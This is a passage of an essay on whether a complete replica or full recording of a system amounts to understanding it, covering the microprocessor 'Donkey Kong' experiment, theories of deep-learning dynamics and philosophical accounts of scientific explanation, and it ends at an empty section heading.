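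They also averaged the activity within five areas of the chip, much as an electrode or a brain scanner averages over many neurons. The averages had rhythms that differed from area to area and looked a lot like brain waves. These rhythms are a by-product of the chip's computation, and no part of the chip uses them.

To find out which areas influence which, they used Granger causality, a method that tests whether the past of one signal X helps to predict another signal Y. It compares two equations, here with 20 steps of history:

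```
Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + … + a₂₀Y(t−20) + error
Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + … + a₂₀Y(t−20) + b₁X(t−1) + … + b₂₀X(t−20) + error
```

If the second equation has clearly smaller errors, X is said to "Granger-cause" Y. (The version used here also includes the past of the other areas in both equations.) Some of the results were correct and some were wrong, but nobody could have told which without the chip's design. The method correctly found that the decoder affects the status bits, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero, and that the registers affect the accumulator, where results of arithmetic go. In Donkey Kong, however, two parts of the decoder appeared to communicate, although they work independently. In Pitfall, the method missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

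**Whole-chip activity.** Finally, they recorded all 3,510 transistors at once. Some were nearly silent and others very active, and the rhythm of activity differed between games, but it was hard to learn more from the raw recording. They therefore used dimensionality reduction, which looks for a few patterns that together account for most of the activity. Their method approximates the table of activity X, with a row for each transistor and a column for each time step, as the product WH of two much smaller tables with no negative numbers. W contains how much each transistor contributes to each pattern, and H contains the strength of each pattern at each time step. They chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results.

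They then compared the six patterns with 25 known signals on the chip. One pattern closely followed the clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. This was the most successful of the analyses, but knowing that a processor has a clock and uses memory does not explain how it adds or follows a program.

The factorization also compressed the data very well. For 100,000 time steps, X has 351 million entries, while W and H together have about 621,000. Padamsey's view that understanding is a kind of compression needs qualifying here. The six patterns briefly describe what the chip did while starting one game. Unlike the short account of the chip's design, they can't be used to predict what it would do with a different program.

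### What the experiment tests

When a study of the brain falls short, researchers can usually blame missing data. Jonas and Kording had all the data on the chip and knew that a short account of how it worked existed, so the problem was their methods or their choice of behaviours to record.

The researchers chose the chip because it has a short description, so the result doesn't show that a brain has one too. If von Neumann was right that the wiring of the visual brain is its own simplest description, these methods will fail there because there is no short description to find. But they also fail on the chip, so a failure on the brain is poor evidence for his suggestion.

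The replica was still essential, and Jonas and Kording stress that they could not have done any of this without the map of the chip. They lacked a way to work out the design from the map, and they think better theories would have helped most. If they had not known the design but had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for one. Theorists of the brain's compass worked in roughly this way when they described a circuit that could do the job before anyone had found it in a fly.

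### Is a chip too different from a brain?

Neuroscientists were split when Jonas presented the work at a workshop in 2015. Some said they had had the same idea years earlier, and others said he was attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Terrence Sejnowski told the magazine that the comparison was "provocative, but misleading". Unlike a chip, which responds the same way every time, a brain responds variably, has spare circuits that take over when others fail, and rewires itself as it learns.

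Jonas and Kording reply that most of these differences make the chip easier to study. It has no noise and far fewer parts, and no healthy region hides the effect of damage by taking over from a damaged one. This is a good reply, but it doesn't cover every method. Averaging over neighbouring neurons makes sense if they do similar jobs, as the neurons within one wedge of the fly's compass do. Neighbouring transistors may do different jobs, so averaging could fail on a chip but still work on parts of a brain.

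Sejnowski's best point is that the same chip can run any game, but in a brain "the software is the hardware", because synapses store what an animal has learned. A group of neurons that an animal needs for only one behaviour might therefore really be specialised for it. This makes the Donkey Kong transistor a less worrying precedent for neuroscience, and Jonas and Kording accept that a large mammal's brain is far more specialised than the processor. Even so, finding the part of the brain that recognises faces doesn't explain how it does so.

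Sejnowski also objects that people designed the chip, while brains evolved. Schultz describes an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell that suggests evolution makes the task harder. Bird and Layzell let real electronic circuits evolve, selecting the ones that came closest to producing a steady oscillation at a chosen frequency. About half the runs got within 1 percent of the target, but the circuits looked like no known oscillator. Some stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron nearby. The engineers resorted to disconnecting things at random, much like Lazebnik's biologists, until they realised that they had evolved a radio that was picking up the oscillations of a nearby computer, with a strip of metal on the circuit board as its aerial.

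This is also a warning for people who build replicas. Simulations of the evolved circuits did not oscillate, even after the engineers added the small electrical side effects they expected in the real components. The simulations left out the computer next to the circuit, which nobody could have known to include without first understanding what the circuit did.

A neuroscientist might also object that starting up three video games is a poor set of behaviours to study, and Jonas and Kording largely agree. Disabling transistors would have been much more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one addition. They used whole games because neuroscientists can't yet make a brain do just one thing. This limits what the experiment proves, because someone who could write any program for the chip could test its adder on chosen numbers and might well discover the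 carry rule.

Michael Lewicki, an expert on neural processing, told Communications of the ACM that one group's failure doesn't mean a whole field would fail after decades of developing specialised tools. This seems right. Jonas and Kording also judged the results themselves, already knowing how the chip works. They did not ask a team with no knowledge of the chip to study it as a laboratory would, using the result of each experiment to plan the next.

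### Defining success

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that knowing the answer can mislead in the other direction as well, because researchers may credit a method with finding what they already knew. Lindsay would rather test methods on trained networks, whose workings are as mysterious to us as a brain's. (*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) also notes that researchers who study the two face many of the same problems.) Without an answer to check against, success has to depend on further experiments. Lindsay proposes four grades:

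1. the analysis gives nothing interpretable;
2. it gives some intuition, but nothing precise enough to act on;
3. it suggests a specific new experiment;
4. someone does the experiment and it comes out as predicted.

For example, suppose an analysis of a network that reads handwritten digits separates its activity into patterns for the digit and patterns for specks of noise in the image. If removing the noise patterns makes the network read digits more accurately, as it should, the analysis reaches the top grade. On this scale, most of the chip results would rank low, though the link between one pattern and the clock might have suggested an experiment.

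*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (Gurushankar and Grover, 2021) gives a stricter definition. It starts from Lazebnik's idea that if you understand something, you can fix it. The systems in the paper consist of nodes joined by one-way links. At each step, every node calculates a new value from its own value, the values of the nodes that link to it, and sometimes one symbol of input. An intervention changes what one node calculates at one step.

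The researcher may look at everything inside the system, but must then write a computer program that passes a test. Someone picks a behaviour from a list, and the program has to name the smallest set of interventions that would produce it, or report that no set of L or fewer interventions would. The program can be at most M bits long and may try out at most Q sets of interventions first. The limit M rules out a table of every possible intervention and its effect, and the limit Q stops the program from running a replica of the system over and over until something works. The definition combines two standards discussed earlier, compression and knowing the effect of a change in advance.

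One example is a small network that has to deliver two bits, a and b, to both of two destinations. The first destination receives a directly, and the second receives b directly. Each must get its missing bit through a shared middle link that can carry only one bit, so the network sends a XOR b along it. If a is 1 and b is 0, the middle link carries 1. The first destination then computes b as 1 XOR 1 = 0, and the second computes a as 0 XOR 1 = 1.

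Someone who understands this can say at once where to intervene. Altering the direct link that brings a to the first destination changes only the output there, altering the direct link that brings b to the second changes only the output there, and altering the middle link changes both. But there are only three answers here, so someone could pass the test by memorising them without understanding.

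In a bigger example, a message travels along the diagonal of an N by N grid of nodes, and the task is to make it come out at some other node. For the node at (5, 2), it is enough to change (3, 2), (4, 2) and (5, 2) so that each copies the node before it, starting from (2, 2) on the diagonal. The general rule is to step from the target towards the diagonal until the two coordinates are equal. On a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, a table would need a million entries, while a program that uses the rule needs only a few instructions and room for two 10-bit coordinates.

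Gurushankar and Grover also prove that no general method can reverse engineer every system of this kind if the nodes can hold infinitely many values. Such systems can carry out any computation that a computer can. Suppose a general method could find the changes needed to give any system a chosen behaviour. It would find no change necessary if, and only if, the system already had that behaviour, so we could use it to decide whether any system had the behaviour. But Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no program can decide this for every possible program. The proof doesn't apply to systems whose nodes hold only finitely many values, such as the 6502, and it doesn't stop anyone from understanding a particular system, as the grid shows.

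People can intervene successfully in a system without understanding it well. Kamoun (2017) argues in *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?* that biologists who edit genomes can "hack" an organism much as a programmer changes software, without a deep grasp of the organism's complexity. A lucky hack would meet the definition if the list of desired behaviours had only one entry. The definition is demanding only when the list is long and the program has to be short.

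Gurushankar and Grover were thinking of brain surgery, where each extra intervention may mean another implant. They discuss the brain's reward network, which is involved in addiction. One region of it has a "hotspot" that strengthens the response to an addictive stimulus and a "coldspot" that weakens it. Suppose the region sends signals to two other areas, and we want to reduce both signals to half the hotspot's activity H. If both signals are H − C, where C is the coldspot's activity, then setting C to H/2 at a shared source reduces both with one intervention. If the second signal is H/C instead, C has to be 2 to reduce it to H/2, so the two signals may need separate interventions. In both cases the hotspot raises the signals and the coldspot lowers them. Neuroscientists often know effects of this kind, but a surgeon looking for the smallest intervention would need to know what the nodes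 of the reward network calculate, and neuroscientists don't know that yet.

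## 2015 onwards: networks that are fully visible and still unexplained

Neuroscientists don't know what the nodes of the brain's reward network calculate. In an artificial network, anyone who has the file of weights can look this up. In 2015 Gao and Ganguli used this difference to ask how anyone would get from complete data on a circuit to understanding it. They imagined that experimental neuroscience had completely succeeded, so that researchers could record every connection in part of a brain, the activity of every neuron as the animal behaved, and the changes in its synapses as it learned.

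Researchers know every weight in an artificial network, every activation (the number that a unit passes on), the rule that adjusts the weights, and every example the network has learned from. They can also run almost any experiment on it. By 2015 such networks could recognise faces and translate between languages. Yet Gao and Ganguli wrote that "a meaningful understanding of how these networks work still eludes us", and that nobody had a suitable benchmark for such an understanding.

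The 6502 chip that Jonas and Kording studied two years later was just as visible, but the engineers who designed it could explain it. Nobody has a designer's knowledge of a trained network, because training determined its weights.

### Which details matter?

Gao and Ganguli proposed building a hierarchy of models, in which each model leaves out more detail than the one below it and predicts some aspects of behaviour. If a model predicts a behaviour equally well without a certain detail, that detail doesn't matter for that behaviour.

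FitzHugh's two-variable version of the Hodgkin–Huxley equations is a step in such a hierarchy of models. It explains why a neuron has a threshold, but it has no separate sodium current, so it can't reproduce the effect of pufferfish poison. Each model is best for some questions, so a hierarchy is more useful than a single simplest model.

A model may also be simple because the experiment was simple. When neuroscientists record from hundreds of neurons, they often find that a few combined patterns account for most of the activity. Gao and Ganguli showed mathematically that the task sets an upper limit on the number of patterns. If a monkey only reaches in one of eight directions, and its neurons respond smoothly to direction and time, a few patterns will account for most of the activity however many neurons the researchers record. So a simple description of a brain's activity during an easy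 task is weak evidence that its activity during a hard task can also be described simply.

### Lillicrap and Kording's argument

Kording returned to the problem with Timothy Lillicrap in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), which starts by comparing a network's code with the trained network. A program that defines a network and trains it to recognise objects takes fewer than 100 lines. Researchers understand these lines, teach them to students and adapt them to new problems. But the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to those weights.

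Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To understand a system in a meaningful way, people need a compact description of it.
2. A network that performs a task well has to contain the knowledge that the task requires.
3. For tasks such as recognising objects, most of that knowledge comes from the world, and the world has no compact description.
4. So the finished network probably has no compact description that works as well as the network does.
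5. The recipe for making it is compact, so the recipe is the part we can understand.

Their recipe consists of the architecture (the layout of the units), the objective of training, and the learning rule that adjusts the weights. They think the same division holds for brains, so neuroscientists should study how genes set up the brain and how synapses change, and worry less about exactly which neurons connect to which. They suggest asking how the brain "learns to work" rather than how it works.

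Lillicrap and Kording use games to illustrate what they mean by compact. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows just three rules can never lose. For the board game Go, they estimate 10¹⁶⁰⁰ possible games, assuming 800 moves with 100 reasonable choices each time. People have long written instruction books for Go without reducing expert play to a short list of rules. However many rules a player learns, the remaining ones would still improve their game a lot.

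The number of possible games is poor evidence that Go has no simple rule for perfect play. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Large heaps allow an enormous number of possible games, but one rule gives perfect play: write the heap sizes in binary and leave an even number of 1s in every column. From heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), the winning move is to reduce the 3 to 1. The failure of the instruction books is better evidence that Go has no such rule, although someone could still find one.

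Go is also a poor example of knowledge that comes from a complicated world. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero became stronger than any human by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. Its weights therefore have a short description in Kolmogorov's sense, consisting of the training program, the rules of Go and whatever fixes the program's random choices. Recovering the weights from this description means repeating the whole training, which took an enormous amount of computing, so the network is compressible but deep in Bennett's sense.

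### An incompressible world

Lillicrap and Kording's better example is balloons. Most adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. Nobody could work these facts out from general principles, and we surely aren't born knowing them. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object and know many facts about each, so a system with the same abilities has to store at least that much information.

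By 2019 engineers could train small networks to imitate big ones, but according to Lillicrap and Kording, they couldn't readily get below about 100,000 weights (adjustable numbers) for ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs. A well-known network for the same test had about 60 million, so most weights in such networks are probably surplus. But 100,000 weights are still too many for anyone to read and see how the network recognises a cat.

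Even if a network's knowledge is incompressible, it doesn't follow that we can't understand how the network works. A telephone directory can't be made much shorter without losing numbers, but it's easy to learn how to use. Someone who knows that the names are in alphabetical order can predict which numbers will be lost if a page falls out. A network's knowledge of balloons might likewise be a long list of facts that the network looks up by a short method.

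Lillicrap and Kording want more than this. Their description would have to be good enough to write a working network directly, without training one, so it would have to contain the facts as well as the method. They accept that someone may one day find an "intermediate language" for doing this. Researchers who look for circuits inside trained networks mostly want to find the method. That goal is more modest, and the argument about balloons doesn't refute it.

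### Why a brain is not like a gas

Many neuroscientists hope for a short description of the brain's activity that still works for complex tasks, and they often cite the gas law as an example. Lillicrap and Kording argue that the comparison fails. The atoms of a gas are identical and interchangeable, and the effects of past events on them fade quickly, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and may carry the effects of events as far back as the animal's birth.

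Lillicrap and Kording add that a compact model can't perform a task whose content isn't compact. This is true, but a short theory of a network could still answer a few questions that people care about, as the gas law does for gases, without being able to perform the network's task. Lillicrap and Kording also allow for this, and think simplified models of how the brain controls eye movements, for example, might help to predict those movements.

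### Does the recipe predict anything?

Suppose we know exactly how an image network was built and trained, and we want to predict whether it will correctly label a photograph of a cat on a skateboard. It probably will, because its training rewarded correct labels. Here we are reasoning from what the network is for, as Marr did with the cash register. This approach works well for ordinary photographs but badly for strange ones, which are usually the ones we worry about.

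To say more, we would also need the training photographs, because the same recipe produces a different network from different examples. Together, the recipe, the training photographs and the random starting weights determine every weight of the finished network. But using the recipe would mean training a replica of the network and showing it the photograph, which would be slower than copying the network's file and running the copy.

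The recipe is more useful for questions about other networks. Lillicrap and Kording imagine giving a trained ImageNet network to someone who has no idea how learning works. That person could use it for little beyond the task it already does, whereas someone with the recipe could train a network to read X-rays. So the recipe helps with building something from one's own design, which is one of the four tests of understanding described earlier.

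Engineers do less well at the second test, which is predicting the effect of a change. They have mostly learned what happens when they alter a recipe by trial and error. To predict it better, they need a theory of learning, and an exact one has existed since 2013 for one simple kind of network.

### A law for linear networks

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) studied linear networks, whose units only add up their weighted inputs, without the extra function that turns negative totals into zero. A linear network with many layers can compute only what a single layer of weights can, so nobody would use one for a hard problem. But it learns in a much more complicated way than a single layer does.

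The simplest case has one input, one unit in the middle and one output, joined by two weights, a and b. The network multiplies its input by ab, and training should bring ab to some target s. Each step changes a weight in proportion to the remaining error and to the other weight:

```
τ da/dt = b(s − ab)
τ db/dt = a(s − ab)
```

Here τ is one divided by the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and t counts passes through the training data. If the two weights start out equal, their product u = ab obeys

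```
τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)
```

When u is small, both weights are small, so neither can change quickly. As they grow, each speeds up the other's growth, until u gets close to s and there is little error left to correct. A graph of u against time is therefore S-shaped, with a long flat start followed by a steep rise. If u starts at exactly zero, it stays there and the network never learns.

Solving the equation gives the time that u takes to get from u₀ to any later value:

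```
t = (τ/2s) ln[ u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u)) ]
```

Starting from 0.001, u reaches 90 percent of its target after about 1.7τ when s = 3 and about 4.6τ when s = 1. With a learning rate of 0.001, these times are about 1,700 and 4,600 passes through the data.

In larger networks, s measures the strength of a pattern in the training data. Suppose a network has to learn the properties of a canary and a salmon, with one input for each animal and one output for each property. Both animals breathe, eat, move and have eyes, but only the canary flies and only the salmon swims. These facts contain two patterns, what the animals have in common and how they differ. The strengths of these patterns, called singular values, are 3 and 1.

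Saxe and colleagues showed that, from suitable starting weights, each pattern follows the equation for u as if the other weren't there. We can therefore calculate what the network will answer about the canary at any time during training:

| Time | Each shared property | Flies | Swims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0τ | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 1.7τ | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 3.0τ | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 4.6τ | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

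The correct answers are 1, 1 and 0. At 1.7τ the network has nearly learned what the two animals share, but it rates the canary almost as likely to swim as to fly. We can predict this mistake from the recipe and two numbers that summarise the data, without training a network.

A network with a single layer of weights would not make it. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) shows that such a network learns all patterns at essentially the same time, whatever their strength. In the canary example, both patterns would reach 90 percent after about 2.3τ. Adding layers changes the order in which a network learns patterns, even when the extra layers don't let it compute anything new.

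We can also use the theory to predict how changing the network's design would change what it ends up learning. Saxe and colleagues restate an older result about linear networks. If the middle layer has fewer units than there are patterns in the data, the network will have learned only the strongest patterns by the end of training. With one unit in the middle, our network wouldn't learn to tell the canary from the salmon, however long we trained it. It would give each animal a score of 0.5 for both flying and swimming.

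These results pass Feynman's test, since we can describe the solutions without running anything. But the exact solution assumes special starting weights and uncorrelated inputs. Saxe and colleagues tested how much these assumptions matter on 32 items with 1,000 properties each, generated from a branching family tree. Linear networks with small random starting weights followed the predicted curves quite closely, and so did a non-linear network. They warned that the match with the non-linear network probably depends on the problem.

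The review chapter *Neural networks* (2023) calls an exact solution for networks of any depth and any kind of data a "gold standard" for understanding deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. So far, researchers have come close to such a solution only for linear networks.

### Learning mechanics

In April 2026, fourteen researchers argued in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026, revised November 2026) that results like this one are the beginnings of a science, which they call learning mechanics. They want a mathematical theory of training that deals mainly in averages and totals and makes numerical predictions that experiments could prove wrong. (This is Jamie Simon, not Herbert Simon of the two watchmakers.)

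In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that supported the research, Kunin said that the obstacle to a theory is "not the opacity of the problem" but its complexity. The paper describes five ways of dealing with that complexity:

- solving simplified networks exactly, as with the linear law;
- studying what happens as a network becomes infinitely large;
- finding simple equations that fit measurements of real networks;
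- working out how each setting of the training process affects the rest;
- looking for behaviour that very different networks share.

**Infinitely large networks.** Jamie Simon told Imbue that a box of 100 gas particles is very hard to describe, but gets easier to describe as more particles are added. Neural networks also get easier to describe when theorists let the number of units in each layer grow without limit, because they only need to track how many units have each set of weights, not each individual unit.

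If we swap two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, the network still computes the same thing. Units are therefore interchangeable in the sense the gas analogy requires, which partly answers the objection to it. Lillicrap and Kording's point about memory is harder to answer. A gas soon loses all trace of its history, but the distribution of weights in a trained network depends on everything the network has learned.

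Even so, the theory predicts how much the weights will change during training. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network of 200 units learns to match the output of a network with only three. The experimenters multiply the learner's output by a fixed number. If the number is small (0.1), the learner's weights grow and gather around the three directions that the other network uses. If it is large (30), the weights hardly move, even though the error falls. This one number in the recipe therefore largely determines whether the units come to represent the structure behind the data. We can use the recipe to answer some questions about a finished network, as long as they concern its units in general.

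The best-known simple equation for these networks is the scaling law. Within a family of similar networks, the error on new examples falls as a power of the network's size, the amount of data and the amount of computing. If the exponent for size were 0.1, each tenfold increase in size would cut the error by about a fifth. Engineers can therefore forecast the error of a network they haven't built yet, but they first have to measure the exponent on smaller ones. The November version of the paper reports recent progress, but no method that reliably predicts exponents for realistic networks without measuring them first.

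Another equation concerns the curvature of the error, or how sharply it bends as the weights change. When engineers use all the training data for every step, the curvature in the most sharply bent direction usually rises and then levels off near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. The 2 can be derived from the simplest case, in which the error is ½kx², with curvature k, and each step multiplies x by 1 − ηk. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. At k = 150, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so x jumps from side to side but shrinks. At k = 250, the factor is −1.5, and the jumps grow. In a real network, the growing jumps push the weights towards places where the error bends less, which brings the curvature back to the limit. Theorists can explain this return to the limit quite well, but not why the curvature rises in the first place.

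Before training a network, engineers have to choose its learning rate and many other settings, and trying out several values on a very large network costs too much. Maximal update parameterization, or µP, rescales the settings as the layers get wider, so that the learning rate that works best for a narrow network remains nearly the best for a wide one. Jamie Simon compares this to testing a small model of a bridge, which is informative only if the engineer knows how forces change with size. He told Imbue that µP was widely used around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that it is now part of how people think about enlarging models.

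**Shared behaviour.** In 2015 Gao and Ganguli asked which properties are common to all the networks that can solve a given task, since the others may be accidents of how each one learned. Simon and colleagues describe how some image generators, which turn random noise into pictures, can produce nearly identical pictures from the same noise even when their architectures are quite different. Networks trained in different ways also seem to represent their inputs similarly, more so as they get larger and better. But this result depends a lot on how researchers measure similarity, and Kunin warned in the interview that very different things can look alike when each consists of thousands of numbers.

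### What learning mechanics leaves out

Simon and colleagues acknowledge that they have exact solutions for networks that are linear in their inputs or in their weights, but no general theory of networks that are linear in neither, which include all useful ones. Nobody has proved that large finite networks behave like infinite ones in the ways that matter. They expect a first-principles theory of large language models to take considerable time.

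More fundamentally, they say that learning mechanics will be "too low-level" to answer questions about meaning on its own. They invite the reader to try writing a function that distinguishes dogs from cats using the brightness of each pixel, and say that people invented deep learning because such functions are hard to write down. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities and personality to psychology. They think we will need all three.

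This is close to Lillicrap and Kording's division between the recipe and the weights, though more hopeful about both. Jamie Simon told Imbue that the complexity is in the data, while the model "can be kind of dumb". The linear law let us predict how the network would learn about the canary because two numbers summarised everything relevant in the data. Nobody knows which numbers would do the same for millions of photographs, or how many it would take. If a few hundred were enough, the theory could eventually explain a good deal of what a real network learns. But if it took as many numbers as the data itself contains, Lillicrap and Kording would be right about the most interesting cases. Simon and colleagues include a theory of natural data among their ten open problems, which they expect learning mechanics to solve in the next decade.

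### Sceptics and replies

*Quick paper review*, a response on the Alignment Forum, finds the paper's case that there will be some theory more convincing than its case that the theory will be broad or useful. The reviewer says theorists have mostly explained what experimenters already knew. The main exception is work on settings such as µP, but people could have found those methods by experiment or with a much simpler model. After talking to engineers, the reviewer also concluded that academic theories of this kind had not been useful in practice for large language models.

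This conflicts with what Jamie Simon said about µP. Both accounts rest on conversations and impressions, so it is hard to know how much weight to give them. But a simpler derivation doesn't count against the theory. If a toy model of a few lines gives the right rule for enlarging a network, it is a good example of the short explanation that people looking for principles want.

Simon and colleagues anticipate the objection that their examples are primitive compared with language models. They reply that "local theories" of small parts of the process can help long before there is a theory of the whole, and cite scaling laws and rules for choosing settings. That seems reasonable, though scaling laws were found by measurement, and theorists are still trying to explain them.

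They respond to the objection that people have searched for a theory for decades without success by arguing that the systems worth explaining are recent. Theorists can now test an idea on a real network quickly, and many more people are working on the problem. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a commentary by a researcher in the field, points out that physicists had to discover the fundamental laws of nature, whereas the lowest-level laws of deep learning are already known because people wrote them. This makes the lack of a theory look more puzzling. Anderson would not have been surprised, since physicists also had every law they needed for superconductivity long before they could explain it. The commentary suggests predicting a scaling exponent as a particularly good test, because that one number depends on the data, the architecture and the training method together.

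Other critics say that we need a theory of data, not of networks. Simon and colleagues think we need both, and the reviewer agrees. The reviewer is least satisfied with their answer to another objection, that AI systems will understand themselves before we do. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that people will probably make the main advances together with AI for some time, and that anyone who wants to oversee powerful systems will need a theory that humans can follow. The first reason depends on the same disputed claim about usefulness, but the last does not. Lillicrap and Kording had already raised the possibility that a superhuman AI could understand networks that no person will, and in that case we would have to take its explanations on trust.

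The reviewer's most important criticism is that learning mechanics does not try to find the procedure that any particular network has learned. Even if it succeeded completely, it would not let anyone check a network for a dangerous procedure. Simon and colleagues leave that work to mechanistic interpretability, and hope to give it precise definitions of terms such as "feature".

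## What philosophers count as understanding

Whether learning mechanics could let us understand a network depends partly on what understanding is. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) recounts that Carl Hempel, who shaped much of the twentieth-century debate about explanation, dismissed understanding as a psychological by-product of science. Later philosophers took it more seriously, and their theories differ on what someone gains from a replica.

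### Seeing the consequences without calculating

In 2005 Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed a more careful version of Feynman's standard: a theory is intelligible in a given context if scientists can "recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences" of it without exact calculation. *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2018) describes how de Regt and Dieks contrasted such a theory with an oracle, a black box that predicts every observation correctly. People with an oracle would know what was going to happen, but they couldn't grasp where the predictions came from or develop a feeling for what to expect in a new situation.

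A replica is much like an oracle. Suppose we treat the list of a brain's parts and the rules for how each behaves as a theory of that brain. The theory implies everything the brain will do. But if we can find out what it implies only by running the replica, the theory isn't intelligible to us.

This verdict could change, because intelligibility depends on scientists' skills as well as on the theory. An engineer who worked with a replica for years might learn to foresee some of its behaviour. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of de Regt's *Understanding Scientific Understanding* points out that the criterion is only a sufficient condition, so a theory that fails it may be intelligible in some other way.

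According to de Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, we understand a phenomenon if we can use a theory to predict how the system will behave. To be usable in this way, the theory must be intelligible, but it need not be true. Someone with a false but intelligible theory of the brain could therefore understand the brain better than someone with a perfect copy of it.

### Leaving things out

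Michael Strevens argues in his 2008 book *Depth* that an explanation of an event should contain only what made a difference to it. We start with a true causal model from which the event follows. Then we remove details, or make them less specific, as long as the event still follows.

Suppose we want to explain why a 4-bit adder gives an odd answer for 6 plus 7. The whole wiring list and the two inputs are enough to derive this, but so are the gates for the right-hand column alone, so we can drop the other three columns. We can also replace those gates with "any circuit that writes 1 when exactly one of its two digits is 1". What remains is that one number was even, the other was odd, and the circuit adds. (Strevens also requires the remaining possibilities to involve the same kind of causal process, so we can't add "or somebody soldered the output to 1".)

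A replica contains everything that made a difference, mixed with everything that didn't. It is very good raw material for an explanation because researchers can cut connections and see what changes, as Isbister and colleagues did in their simulated cortex. If von Neumann was right about the visual brain, we could remove very little of the wiring, so Strevens would have to accept nearly all of it as the explanation.

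In Philip Kitcher's theory, science advances understanding by repeatedly using the same patterns of reasoning to derive descriptions of many phenomena (summarised in Freeborn, 2026, *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*). For example, Newton's laws can be used to derive the motion of both cannonballs and planets. This leaves fewer facts that we simply have to accept.

A simulation applies the same few equations to every neuron at every moment, so a defender of replicas could claim that nothing is more unified. But each derivation also needs the wiring list as a premise, and each brain needs its own list. The replica replaces an enormous number of unexplained behaviours with a smaller but still enormous number of unexplained connections. Kitcher could count that as progress, though less than finding a rule that many brains share.

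Freeborn recounts a similar argument among philosophers about trained networks. Prasetya argued in 2022 that networks resist explanation on Kitcher's view, because each needs its own enormously complex derivation. Erasmus and Brunet replied that a derivation can be less unifying than Newton's and still explain something. Their reply seems right, and it also applies to a replica.

### Matching the model to the mechanism

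Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, view replicas more favourably. They argue that a model explains a phenomenon only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism behind it. Under the full rule, which *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) quotes, the model's variables must correspond to components, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between the components.

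The rule is meant to exclude models that only restate what a system does. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, says it is aimed mainly at models consisting of a single principle that gives a system's output for each input but leaves the system a black box. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, compare such models to the claim that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue", or a power to cause sleep.

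Whether a model explains anything also depends on the question. In Siegel and Craver's example, Anna heats a balloon with a hairdryer until it pops. The gas law helps to explain why it popped, because it shows how the volume would have differed at another temperature. But if we ask why gases expand when heated, the gas law only restates that fact mathematically, and the explanation has to involve molecules.

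A perfect replica satisfies the mapping rule completely, since it has a part for every part of the brain. Critics have therefore objected that Kaplan and Craver must always prefer more detail. Ross, in *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, reads them as claiming that a model explains more as it includes more relevant detail. On that reading, the replica would be the best possible explanation.

Craver and Kaplan rejected the charge in a 2020 paper. As Siegel and Craver restate the reply, the rule only separates models that reveal something about the mechanism from models that reveal nothing. It doesn't require every detail or imply that adding details always makes a model more explanatory. A detail matters only if it is relevant to the particular thing we want to explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver has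 also said that an "ideally complete" explanation would often be very unwieldy, and that scientists have legitimate practical reasons to leave things out.

The point about relevance is the stronger of these replies. If scientists omit details only because they are inconvenient, the ideal explanation still contains them, and a critic can say that the replica comes closest to the ideal. But if many details are irrelevant, most of the replica is not part of the explanation. This reply still needs a theory of which details are relevant, which Siegel and Craver list as an open question.

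Craver and Kaplan also separate explaining from understanding. They allow that a model can explain something even if people barely understand the model, so a replica could contain an explanation that its owner doesn't grasp. Craver distrusts the feeling of insight. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, quotes Craver's warning that the pleasure of understanding is "often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding".

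### Useful falsehoods

Catherine Elgin thinks that false statements can be part of genuine understanding. Baumberger cites Elgin among philosophers who point out that much of our scientific understanding rests on idealised models. These models contain falsehoods, so they can't count as knowledge, which is usually taken to require truth. In the ideal gas model, for example, molecules have no size and don't attract each other. This isn't true of any real gas, but the model makes it easy to see why pressure rises with temperature.

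On Elgin's view, the replica's accuracy does little to recommend it as a way to understand the system. McCulloch and Pitts gave their model neurons none of the chemistry of real ones, which made it possible to prove what a network of them could do. Strevens takes roughly the more conservative position that such falsehoods are harmless only because we know that what they misdescribe makes little difference. On either view, a model can be more useful for understanding because it departs from its target, which a replica by definition cannot do.

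### Neural networks as models of the brain

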